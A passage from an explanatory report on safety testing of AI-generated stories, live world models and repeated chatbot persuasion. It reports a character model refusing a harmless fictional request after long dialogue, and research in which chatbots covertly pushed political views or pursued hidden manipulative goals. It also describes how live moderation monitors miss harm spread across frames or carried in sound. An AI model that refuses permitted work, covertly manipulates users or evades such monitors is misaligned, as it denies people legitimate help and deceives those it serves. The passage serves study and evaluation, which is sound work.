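The codes in the table don't capture that difference. The same five scenes may work as a warning if the young man's sister narrates the film and the camera returns to the frightened shopkeeper, or as an advertisement if the music is triumphant and the camera never returns to the shopkeeper. Evaluators need a second set of codes for how the film treats the escalation: whether anyone answers the group's arguments, what happens to its victims, and whether the story rewards those who join. The television researchers' code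 for anti-violence themes served a similar purpose.

An unhappy ending is not enough to make a film safe. If a radicalised young man dies in his attack and the film presents him as a martyr, his death is part of the appeal. A film can also condemn a bomb-maker throughout and still show a working recipe. The recipe is dangerous however the film portrays him, so the scene itself needs an ordinary check.

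Characters can also become too cautious. In the interview dialogues, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters increasingly refused harmless requests. Gemma 3, playing the witch Mary Sibley, was asked how to stage a massacre for a television show. At first it gave advice about consequences, silence and broken lives. After 102 rounds it refused, "even for a fictional TV show". The first answer was more useful to a writer and came closer to showing what violence does to people.

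The distinction is weaker when a character speaks directly to the user, and fiction can turn into belief, as it has in the chat logs of real users. A novelist can end the book with the young man's regret, but a player may switch off the game just after the companion has argued for going after the rival captain, before the story reaches any regret.

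## Generated worlds that respond to the player

In most video games, an AI companion walks through streets that artists built before release. In a generated world, a model also produces the streets, as the player walks through them. If the player turns left at the harbour, the model may add a fish market that would never have existed had the player turned right.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, describe how their open model LingBot-World 2.0 does this. It generates each new frame according to the probability

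p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ),

where xₜ is the frame at time t and aₜ is the player's input at that time. The next frame therefore depends on the earlier frames and on everything the player has done so far. An input can be a camera movement or a written prompt, such as a request for a snowstorm.

A frame from the second hour can't exist until the player has supplied an hour of inputs. Rating boards, which examine a game's content or its publisher's disclosures, would have no finished work to review before release. The same inputs can also produce different worlds, because the formula gives probabilities rather than fixed outcomes. Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, a help page for the company's generated worlds, warns that reusing a prompt "can generate different results". If a player reports that a shopkeeper shouted a slur, a moderator needs a recording to check the complaint,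 because the same prompt may not reproduce the scene.

### Google's three-minute worlds

Google DeepMind previewed its world model Genie 3 in August 2025. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced a web app for it the following January, open to adults in the United States who subscribed to Google's AI Ultra plan. Each world lasted 60 seconds. The announcement lists this limit among the areas Google wanted to improve, so it was more a technical constraint than a safeguard.

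The next model, Genie 4, was open only to selected testers in late October, when Gangwar reported on it in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026). Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, as Rivas and Kumar announced in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026), and to developers through its programming interface a day later. AI Pro subscribers can join a waiting list. Worlds made with Genie 3 can now last three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

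The three-minute limit leaves little time for a character to drift or for a player to absorb a repeated lesson, but it applies to each generation, and a player can start another. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) also lists "world chaining" among the new features of Genie 3. If this means joining one world to the next, a session could last much longer than three minutes.

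According to its help page in October, Google required users to be at least 18 and prohibited them from knowingly generating harmful content. Google also said there that it might refuse some requests and that the app had precautions to protect minors and uploaded photos of people. Players could flag offensive clips afterwards. All video and audio from Project Genie carries SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated media, which can help trace clips shared outside the app.

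Genie 4 makes it harder to rely on a check of the opening prompt. According to Google's announcement, as quoted in らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), players can "prompt mid-session to change the world", and the sound ranges from background noise to character dialogue. A player could request a quiet village, look around for a minute and then ask for a massacre. Each new prompt therefore needs its own check, which should take the existing world into account. The dialogue needs checking too, since a character can make a threat in a scene that looks peaceful.

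### Checking a stream while it plays

With ordinary video generation, a company can check the finished clip before anyone watches it. A live stream removes that opportunity. Runway, which makes video generators, published its answer in September 2026, when it had designed and tested a moderation system for real-time models it was preparing to release. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes three checks:

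| Check | What it covers | What the player has watched by then |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The prompt and any uploaded image or video | Nothing |
| Live check | Frames from the stream as it plays | Everything up to the halt |
| Final check | The full video, before download or sharing | Everything |

For the live check, Runway sends frames to CoPE-B, a moderation model from Zentropi, and halts the stream if the model finds a violation. CoPE-B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them at a time, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller model. A review takes less than half a second on average.

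McDowell gives two figures for how long a violation could stay on screen, less than a second in one sentence and less than half a second in another. The first is more believable, because a violation may have to wait for the system to send the next frame. If the system sends a frame every g seconds and needs r seconds to review it, a violation that starts at a random moment stays visible for an average of

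g/2 + r

seconds. With one frame per second and a half-second review, that is one second on average and 1.5 seconds at worst. Runway hasn't published the interval between frames, and a violation that fits between two frames could escape the live check altogether.

In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content. Borderline prompts were more likely to pass, and they sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited material, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. A glimpse of nudity is a small failure if the viewer is an adult, but a second may be long enough for an image of a mutilated body to upset someone. Fast review limits exposure only when CoPE-B catches the violation. Runway reports neither recall nor a false-positive rate, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of violations it catches.

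False alarms are more disruptive here than in a check on a finished film. A reviewer can dismiss a wrong flag on a film before it affects anyone, but a wrong flag on a stream ends the player's session at once. Suppose that the system reviews one frame per second and wrongly flags one harmless frame in 10,000. Over an hour, if the errors are independent,

P(at least one false halt) = 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30.

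The same system would wrongly halt less than 2% of three-minute worlds. If its errors cluster, they would interrupt fewer sessions, but a company that lengthens its sessions will still need a more accurate classifier.

### What the live check misses

A player might walk past an immigrant family carrying boxes into a house, then step through the next door and find termites swarming over a beam. Each frame is harmless on its own, so checking frames separately gives no reason to halt the stream. McDowell acknowledges that a frame can look fine and still be a problem in the context of the full video, and gives this as the reason for the final check. That check protects people who would have received the video, but the player has already watched the whole sequence by the time it runs.

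The same is true of a companion that grows vindictive over several hours, or a world where asking for help always backfires. If the recording is long, the final check is also limited by the weaknesses of current models on feature films, such as their difficulty in finding the scenes that matter. The live check may also miss sound, including what characters say, because Runway's description of it covers only frames.

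The most effective check for picture stories was the session monitor, which read all the user's requests together. It would work less well in a generated world, where most requests are key presses. Holding down the "forward" key for a minute gives a monitor almost nothing to assess.

LingBot-World 2.0 includes an AI agent, called the director, that could help with safety monitoring. The director studies the scene and proposes events in text, such as an approaching storm, which the video model then renders. A monitor could read these proposals in order and block one before the video model renders it. Gao and colleagues built the director to keep the world interesting and don't present it as a safety tool, so this use would still need testing. The monitor would also miss anything the video model adds on its own.

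Several people can play in one LingBot world at the same time, so one player's prompt can show a gruesome scene to another player who never asked for it. The input check therefore has to consider everyone present. A company that hosts the world can run such a check. But Gao and colleagues have released their models for anyone to use, including a small one that runs on a single graphics card, so someone who runs a world at home can leave out every check.

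### Hours of play and a minute of measurement

Long sessions are technically difficult because each frame becomes part of the input for the next, so errors build up. A slightly smeared wall leads to a more smeared one, and many earlier models produced unusable pictures within minutes. Gao and colleagues ran LingBot-World 2.0 continuously for more than an hour, through 20 different scenarios, and report no visible loss of quality, though this was a single session that they judged by eye.

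*LongForcing* (2026) presents a method for training such models on longer stretches of their own output. It includes snapshots from sessions of up to 24 hours, but its measured tests of interactive worlds last 60 seconds. In those tests, the LongForcing model had a control rate of 87.9%, compared with 40.4% for LingBot-World 2.0, the model that had run for an hour. A world can therefore look good for a long time without responding reliably to the player.

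Wang, Chen and colleagues' *LongWM-Bench* (2026) measures longer sessions, but only by a couple of minutes. Its 300 tasks last 60 to 180 seconds. Half test whether a model keeps following complicated controls, and the other half test whether a place looks the same when the player returns to it. The benchmark scored 12 models on picture quality, stability over time, memory of earlier places, physical plausibility and control. LingBot-World 2.0 did much better on control here, moving the camera in the right direction for 85.4% of movement commands, so its score depends heavily on the test.

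None of the five scores measures harmful content. A world in which a mob burns down a village could score very well if the smoke drifts naturally and the ruins are still there when the player returns.

The memory results do matter for safety, however. The models Lyra 2.0 and Matrix-Game 2.0 both scored about 79 out of 100 for keeping the main character stable from frame to frame. But when the player left a place and returned, Lyra scored 79.8 for similarity to the original view and Matrix-Game only 24.8. Gao and colleagues say that LingBot-World 2.0 also tends to regenerate a place the player left long ago, because the old frames have dropped out of its context window.

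If a player attacks a shopkeeper, walks around the block and comes back, a world model that has lost the earlier frames may show the shop open and the shopkeeper unhurt. The National Television Violence Study found that 84% of violent programmes showed no long-term consequences. Television writers chose to leave these consequences out, but a world model with a short memory may omit them even if its makers want them shown.

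Short tests also have a mathematical limit. *LongForcing* proves that two models can behave identically in every short window yet never produce the same long session. The paper uses this proof to argue for longer training, but the proof applies equally to safety checks.

For example, a stranger might speak to the player in three scenes, telling the truth (T) or lying (L) in each. World A produces the sessions TTT, TLL, LTL and LLT equally often. World B produces TTL, TLT, LTT and LLL equally often. An evaluator who examines only the first two scenes, or only the last two, finds TT, TL, LT and LL equally often in both worlds. Yet the stranger lies in all three scenes in a quarter of world B's sessions and never does so in world A. The evaluator can't tell from two-scene excerpts, however many they collect, in which world the stranger sometimes lies throughout.

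Running a short test many times doesn't solve this problem. Twelve hundred three-minute sessions and 60 one-hour sessions both total 60 hours, and they are about equally informative if violations are equally likely at every moment. But if a companion proposes revenge only after half an hour of grievances, the three-minute sessions will never include the proposal.

### Three and a half billion paths

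Long sessions also give the player more choices. Suppose that a story in a generated world reaches 20 points where the player can do one of three things. The number of paths through it is

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401.

If each path takes ten minutes, playing all of them once would take more than 66,000 years. A real generated world has far more paths, because the player can move at every moment and type any prompt. Even playing every path once would not show every possible frame, since the same choices can lead to different ones.

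Testers can estimate how often something goes wrong from a random sample of sessions, as they can with a large library of films. Deciding what counts as random is harder, because a session, unlike a film in a library, does not exist until somebody plays it, and the result depends on who plays.

Human testers are too slow to play thousands of long sessions, so AI agents would have to play most of them. LingBot-World 2.0 already comes with a "pilot" agent that reads the scene and decides what the character should do next, such as step forward or swing at an enemy. *LongWM-Bench* instead feeds every model a fixed list of actions. This makes the models easy to compare, but the actions can't change in response to the scene, as they would need to when following a stranger down an alley or answering a question. The paper also mentions PlayWorld, a benchmark whose agent adapts its actions to what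 appears on the screen. Both agents were built to play a world, and a safety tester would also have to decide what kind of person they should play as.

### Who should the simulated players be?

The simplest simulated player chooses at random. Suppose that a companion proposes violence only if the player picks the most aggressive option at ten particular points. A random player does this with probability

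(1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000017,

or about once in 59,000 sessions. A test of 3,000 random sessions would find nothing 95% of the time.

Random play can underestimate a risk because real players don't choose at random. Suppose that 1% of real players want revenge and pick the aggressive option 90% of the time. About 35% of them (0.9¹⁰) reach the point where the companion proposes violence. Even if nobody else does, that is 0.35% of all sessions, or roughly 3,500 in a million, which is about 200 times the rate for random players. Random play can also exaggerate a risk, for instance if a world breaks down only when someone walks into a wall for five minutes, which real players rarely do.

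Simulated players modelled on real users can, in principle, be used to estimate the rate that matters to the public. If 1% of them are vengeful, they would reach the violent proposal about ten times in 3,000 sessions. If the simulation left out this 1%, the test might find nothing and give false reassurance. Getting the proportions right requires records of how people play, which only the platform has. A new world has no such records, and its players may behave differently once they have learned what it can do.

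Simulated players that seek out trouble find it most efficiently. If they behave like the vengeful players, about one session in three reaches the violent proposal, so a developer could discover the problem in an afternoon. That does not mean a third of the public will hear it. A test that finds no problems is also hard to interpret, because it covers only the tactics that the simulated players tried. *Fortnite* players soon found ways to make Darth Vader swear, and could share whatever worked.

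| Simulated player | Rate it can estimate | Rate it can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | Violations under random play | Violations in ordinary use |
| Modelled on real users | Violations in ordinary use, if the model of users is accurate | Violations among kinds of players missing from the model |
| Seeks out trouble | How often its own tactics succeed | Violations in ordinary use, or the success of untried tactics |

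Testers can combine the last two by simulating each kind of player separately and then weighting the results:

overall rate = sum over all kinds of players of (share of players × rate for that kind).

For the vengeful players, this is 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035. This group can then receive as many test sessions as the much larger group who mostly look at the scenery, without distorting the total. The simulated players should also include vulnerable players who mean no harm, since a lonely player may reach a cruel scene without looking for one. The audit of mental-health conversations similarly included simulated users with depression or psychosis.

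The weighted rate is only as accurate as the estimated shares. If vengeful players make up 3% of the public instead of 1%, the true rate is three times as high. A company could check its simulation by comparing the paths its simulated players take with those in a sample of real sessions. It would need the players' permission, since a recording of a private fantasy can reveal a great deal about the player.

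### Testing the fourth hour

Runway's account and the results in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, *LongForcing* and *LongWM-Bench* include no safety test of a long session in a generated world or a game run by AI. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works on the safety of world models, but it focuses mainly on how a model's errors lead to unsafe decisions. Its opening example is a robot that loses track of an obstacle and drives into it. That risk is serious, but a robot's world model that predicts obstacles perfectly can still generate scenes unsuitable for children.

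The method for measuring drift in conversations could provide such a test. Simulated players would spend four hours in a world, and evaluators would save copies of the session after three minutes, one hour and four hours. In each copy, the player would ask the companion how to get back at the rival captain. As a control, other simulated players would spend the four hours on uneventful walks.

The world's responses to the player might not get worse over a long session. A video model that keeps only the last few minutes in its context window can't build directly on a grievance from the first hour. This may prevent some slow escalation, but it also removes the consequences of violence. The grievance could still survive in the recent frames, for example as a companion's permanent scowl, or in the memory of a separate language model that writes the dialogue. Gao and colleagues found that characters'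 appearance can gradually change over very long sessions, but they didn't examine whether their behaviour changes too.

Three hundred such sessions would take 1,200 hours of computing, which a company could run in parallel. People would need to watch only the companion's answers. With three copies per session and 30 seconds for each answer, that would be 900 clips, or seven and a half hours of viewing. This would be enough to compare the answers at the three points, but not to find problems unrelated to the question.

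## An eight-week trial of repeated AI persuasion

Comparing a companion's answers after three minutes and after four hours can show whether the companion has changed. To learn whether the player has changed, researchers have to measure people. The closest test of a message that an AI system repeats for weeks is a field experiment with a chatbot.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company could shift its users' opinions by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. Most earlier experiments paid people to have one conversation with a chatbot that was told to persuade them, but people may never have that conversation in ordinary use.

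### Four weeks of ordinary use, then eight weeks of hints

The researchers built a chatbot service on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants used it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would know and trust it before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

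| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view on universal basic income when the subject arose | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Argued openly against the person's view on universal basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |

Universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs and money. The hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences about the policy, at most once per conversation, and only where they fitted naturally. Supporters and opponents of the policy each got arguments against their own view. The researchers paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations. Participants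 knew that they were in a study and might come across persuasive content, but not its topic.

The researchers measured opinions by combining answers to three questions, each on a five-point scale, including one on support for payments of $1,500 a month. They report effects in standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary between people. One standard deviation was about 1.4 points on the scale.

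Eight weeks of covert messages moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points, towards the side the chatbot argued. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In an imaginary vote on the $1,500 payment, the covert messages would have changed the result by one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The overt conversation would have changed it by 21 percentage points.

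Timing accounts for some of this gap. The overt group answered the questions immediately after the conversation, while someone in the covert group might have read the last argument weeks earlier, and the effects of chatbot persuasion fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of one conversation remained after a month, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that 14% remained after five to ten months. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it when they saw that the covert effect was small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. If the overt effect faded as much as the effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, about 0.14 would have remained after a month, still four times the covert effect.

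The effect also didn't clearly grow. Seven weekly surveys repeated one of the three questions, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023. But each estimate had a standard error of nearly 0.02, so a steady rise from zero to 0.034 would have been hard to tell from noise.

### Was there much repetition?

The covert group had 92,308 conversations, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them. Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the group to come across the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the service for all three groups. By the end, the policy had come up in at least one conversation for 60% of the covert group.

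The chatbot did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned the policy. Only 44% of the covert group had a conversation in which it did, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person. In these conversations, the sentences that named the policy came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt group's single conversation. Multiplying 54 by 1.2 gives about 65 words, so the average person in the covert group received less than a third as much argument in eight weeks as the overt group did in one conversation.

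The effect may therefore be small because repeating a message does little to change people, or because the chatbot hardly repeated it.

Low delivery can't explain everything. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If it affected opinions only through those conversations, the average effect on the people it reached was

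0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067.

The covert effect was less than a fifth of the overt effect, although the people reached had an average of 2.7 persuasive conversations. Those conversations contained only about 150 words on the policy, and many took place weeks before the survey. Among participants who had a conversation that suited the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the covert effect was 0.099. Among those who had one within seven days, it was 0.059. The researchers did not randomise these groups, but the pattern is consistent with the effect fading.

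Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who had more persuasive conversations changed their opinions more. They used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the topic would come up. The third of the covert group with the highest predictions averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the lowest third averaged 0.78, but the highest third's opinions moved no further. The trial was too small for this result to show that repetition has little effect. If every persuasive conversation contributed equally, each would move opinions by about 0.03 standard deviations (0.034 / 1.2), so the highest third would have moved only about 0.03 further than the lowest.

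### A hidden message that people did receive

A side experiment helps distinguish between the two explanations. During the four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, choosing at random for each of 4,423 participants. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it.

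The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, five times the effect of the covert messages about basic income. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10. After about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

Hidden persuasion can therefore work when the conversation takes place, which makes low delivery the more convincing explanation for much of the small result. But the comparison is imperfect because the topics differ, and the social-media instruction let the model argue at length while the other limited it to a sentence or two. The side experiment also paid participants for one task rather than repeating a message, so it can't show what repetition adds.

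It does give a rate of fading, from which one can work out what regular delivery might achieve. About 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, which is roughly 84% per week. Suppose that someone had an equally persuasive conversation every week for eight weeks, and that each effect faded at this rate. Just after the eighth conversation, the total would be

1 + 0.84 + 0.84² + … + 0.84⁷ ≈ 4.7

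times the effect of one. The eighth conversation would probably do less than the first, because people tire of an argument or have already moved as far as they are willing to. But the trial can't rule out a substantial build-up, because most people in the covert group never had a second persuasive conversation, let alone an eighth.

The trial is better evidence about what a company could achieve with a discreet instruction. Telling the chatbot to raise the subject more often would expose users to more persuasion, but they would be more likely to notice. Even with the discreet instruction, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was slightly less willing to keep using it.

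The chatbot had to wait for someone to bring up jobs or money, but a generated series can deliver its message in every episode. The children's serial in which telling a parent always backfires repeats that lesson in all eighty episodes. Evidence on that much repetition has to come from television.

### What heavy viewers believe

George Gerbner's team recorded and coded television programmes, and in the 1970s they also began to study whether television's recurring patterns shape viewers' picture of the world. Gerbner's cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television come to believe that the real world resembles the one on screen. The theory concerns the combined effect of all the programmes people watch rather than the effect of any single one.

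To test the theory, researchers identify a pattern in the content, then compare the beliefs of heavy and light viewers. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* reports that crime is at least ten times as common in prime time as in real life. According to *A First Look*, a communication textbook, heavy viewers estimated that 5% of people work in law enforcement, while light viewers said 1%. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives, which Gerbner called the mean world syndrome.

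A meta-analysis of 406 independent samples from television studies since the 1970s found an average correlation of 0.107 between viewing and such beliefs. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found a similar average of 0.123 across 66 samples of social media users. The correlation was higher in studies of specific types of content than in studies of general use.

A correlation of 0.107 means that viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in beliefs (0.107² ≈ 0.011). If both follow a bell curve, the beliefs of the heavier-viewing half of the population differ from those of the lighter-viewing half by about 0.17 standard deviations on average. The average correlation for television has stayed much the same for decades, which suggests that it isn't specific to one period. But small samples gave larger effects than big ones. This can happen when small studies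 with weak results go unpublished, in which case the true average is lower.

The main dispute is over whether watching television causes fear of crime. Someone who lives in a dangerous neighbourhood may fear crime and also stay in and watch television, so viewing and fear would be related even if television changed nobody's mind. Or fear may keep people at home, where they watch more television. Researchers could learn more by following the same people for years, but *A First Look* notes a lack of such studies. Even in those studies, an unmeasured change in someone's life could affect both viewing and fear.

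Random assignment would solve this problem, but researchers would struggle to find people who have never watched television and assign half of them to watch it for a decade. A new medium is easier to study. In a 2006 field study, Dmitri Williams had people play an online role-playing game with many other players. Simply Psychology's *Cultivation Theory In Media* describes a strong correlation that suggests cultivation.

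The chatbot trial can show what caused a change in beliefs, which cultivation studies struggle to do, but it delivered very little exposure compared with the years those studies cover. The 0.17 and the 0.034 measure different things, and neither estimates how eighty episodes would affect a child.

### Experiments with stories

Experiments on persuasion by fiction can also establish cause, and AI makes it easy to produce a different story for every reader. In two experiments reported in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story about their own lives with an AI system that suggested the next few words. Some wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist after cuts to science funding, and others about a day when a cyberattack disabled satellites. Compared with reading a prepared story on the same issue, writing one increased support for satellite security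 by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Both stories made the issue feel closer to the writer's own life by almost the same amount. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest the effects differed because opinions on science funding were already more settled, though other differences between the experiments could also explain the gap.

In another experiment, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, 2026) showed 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or AI-written letters from the year 2050, some written as if from the parent's own imagined child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations, whoever had supposedly written them. The researchers analysed only parents who had opened both of the futures described, which left 659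 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. The groups may therefore no longer have been comparable.

An evaluator who only asks people how much they learned from a story can also underestimate what they retain. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the same five arguments for recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or an AI-run text adventure. The chatbot made the topic seem more important. Players of the adventure reported learning less than essay readers did, but scored higher on a quiz 24 hours later.

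Stories may also affect attitudes towards other people. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), readers of AI-written community stories reported more respect and trust for people with different perspectives when the stories focused on experiences rather than opinions. In *Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?*, 321 college students became more favourable towards political opponents after hearing five AI-generated civic stories. But students randomly assigned more descriptive and emotive versions changed no more than the control group, so it is unclear how much the stories contributed.

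In three experiments by Haoran Chu and colleagues, reported by Neuroscience News in 2024, people became less absorbed in a story and agreed less with the beliefs it expressed when a label attributed it to AI. *Know Your Author* (2026) also varied the label, using AI-written stories of about 200 words, but it mainly measured ratings such as creativity and enjoyment rather than beliefs.

None of these experiments clearly spread its stories over more than one sitting. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave people six or seven minutes to write and measured their opinions immediately afterwards. The letters took about 14 minutes, including the questions. Alavi and colleagues contacted players again the next day, but only to test them. The 321 students may have heard their five stories on different days, but that would still be a very short series.

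Researchers already have methods for studying repeated chatbot sessions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people in the three AI groups were asked to have 12 conversations over three weeks, and 84% completed them all. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had Italian adults discuss one fixed topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. Their interface kept people on topic by telling the model never to let them change the subject. But only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered completed everything and passed the quality checks, and those who stay may be unusually patient or fond of chatbots.

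Repetition may also change how people feel about the speaker. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot and disclosed more to it over successive sessions. Viewers might likewise grow attached to a character in a long series, and so find it more persuasive. A single-session experiment would miss this effect.

### Measuring the work and measuring the audience

A Google DeepMind study suggests that counting a work's persuasive techniques is an unreliable way to predict its effect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in Britain, America and India made decisions about public policy, money or health. Some first talked to a model that was pursuing a hidden goal, and others read information cards. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their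 beliefs or behaviour.

Content audits are still necessary, because users would have good reason to object to a hidden political instruction even if it barely changed their opinions. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could look for such an instruction by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and comparing its answers. An audit combined with viewing or usage records can also measure how often a message reaches people, which was the trial's main surprise, but it can't measure how the message affects them.

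Measuring what the children's serial does to its viewers would be expensive. Researchers couldn't ethically teach children to hide their problems, but they could compare the balanced version with one in which telling a parent nearly always helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations with the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people. An effect of 0.1 would take about 1,570 children per group and, at more than 13 hours each, some 42,000 hours of viewing. An effect as small as 0.034 would take about 13,600 per group. Adjusting for the children's earlier answers would reduce these numbers, as it did in the chatbot trial. Children who stop watching would increase them, and the researchers would have to keep those children in the comparison to avoid the problem with the climate letters.

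Even a large trial can miss severe harm to a few people. The average shift of 0.05 points in the covert group could mean that everyone moved very slightly, or that one person in eighty moved four points, from one end of the scale to the other, and nobody else moved. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that any subgroup was much more susceptible, but comparing subgroups based on age or trust in the chatbot can't identify one unusual person. Researchers should therefore report how many people changed a great deal as well as the average, and compare that number with the control group's, because some people there will also change their answers.

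The people whose chat logs record months of delusion may be so rare that a trial would include none of them. Even if researchers had followed all 1,422 people in the covert group and found no severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2% by the rule of three, or about 2,100 people per million users. Such cases are more likely to come to light through reports from users, families and doctors. Researchers can't calculate a rate from those reports, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported, but they can learn which kinds of harm to ask about in the next trial.
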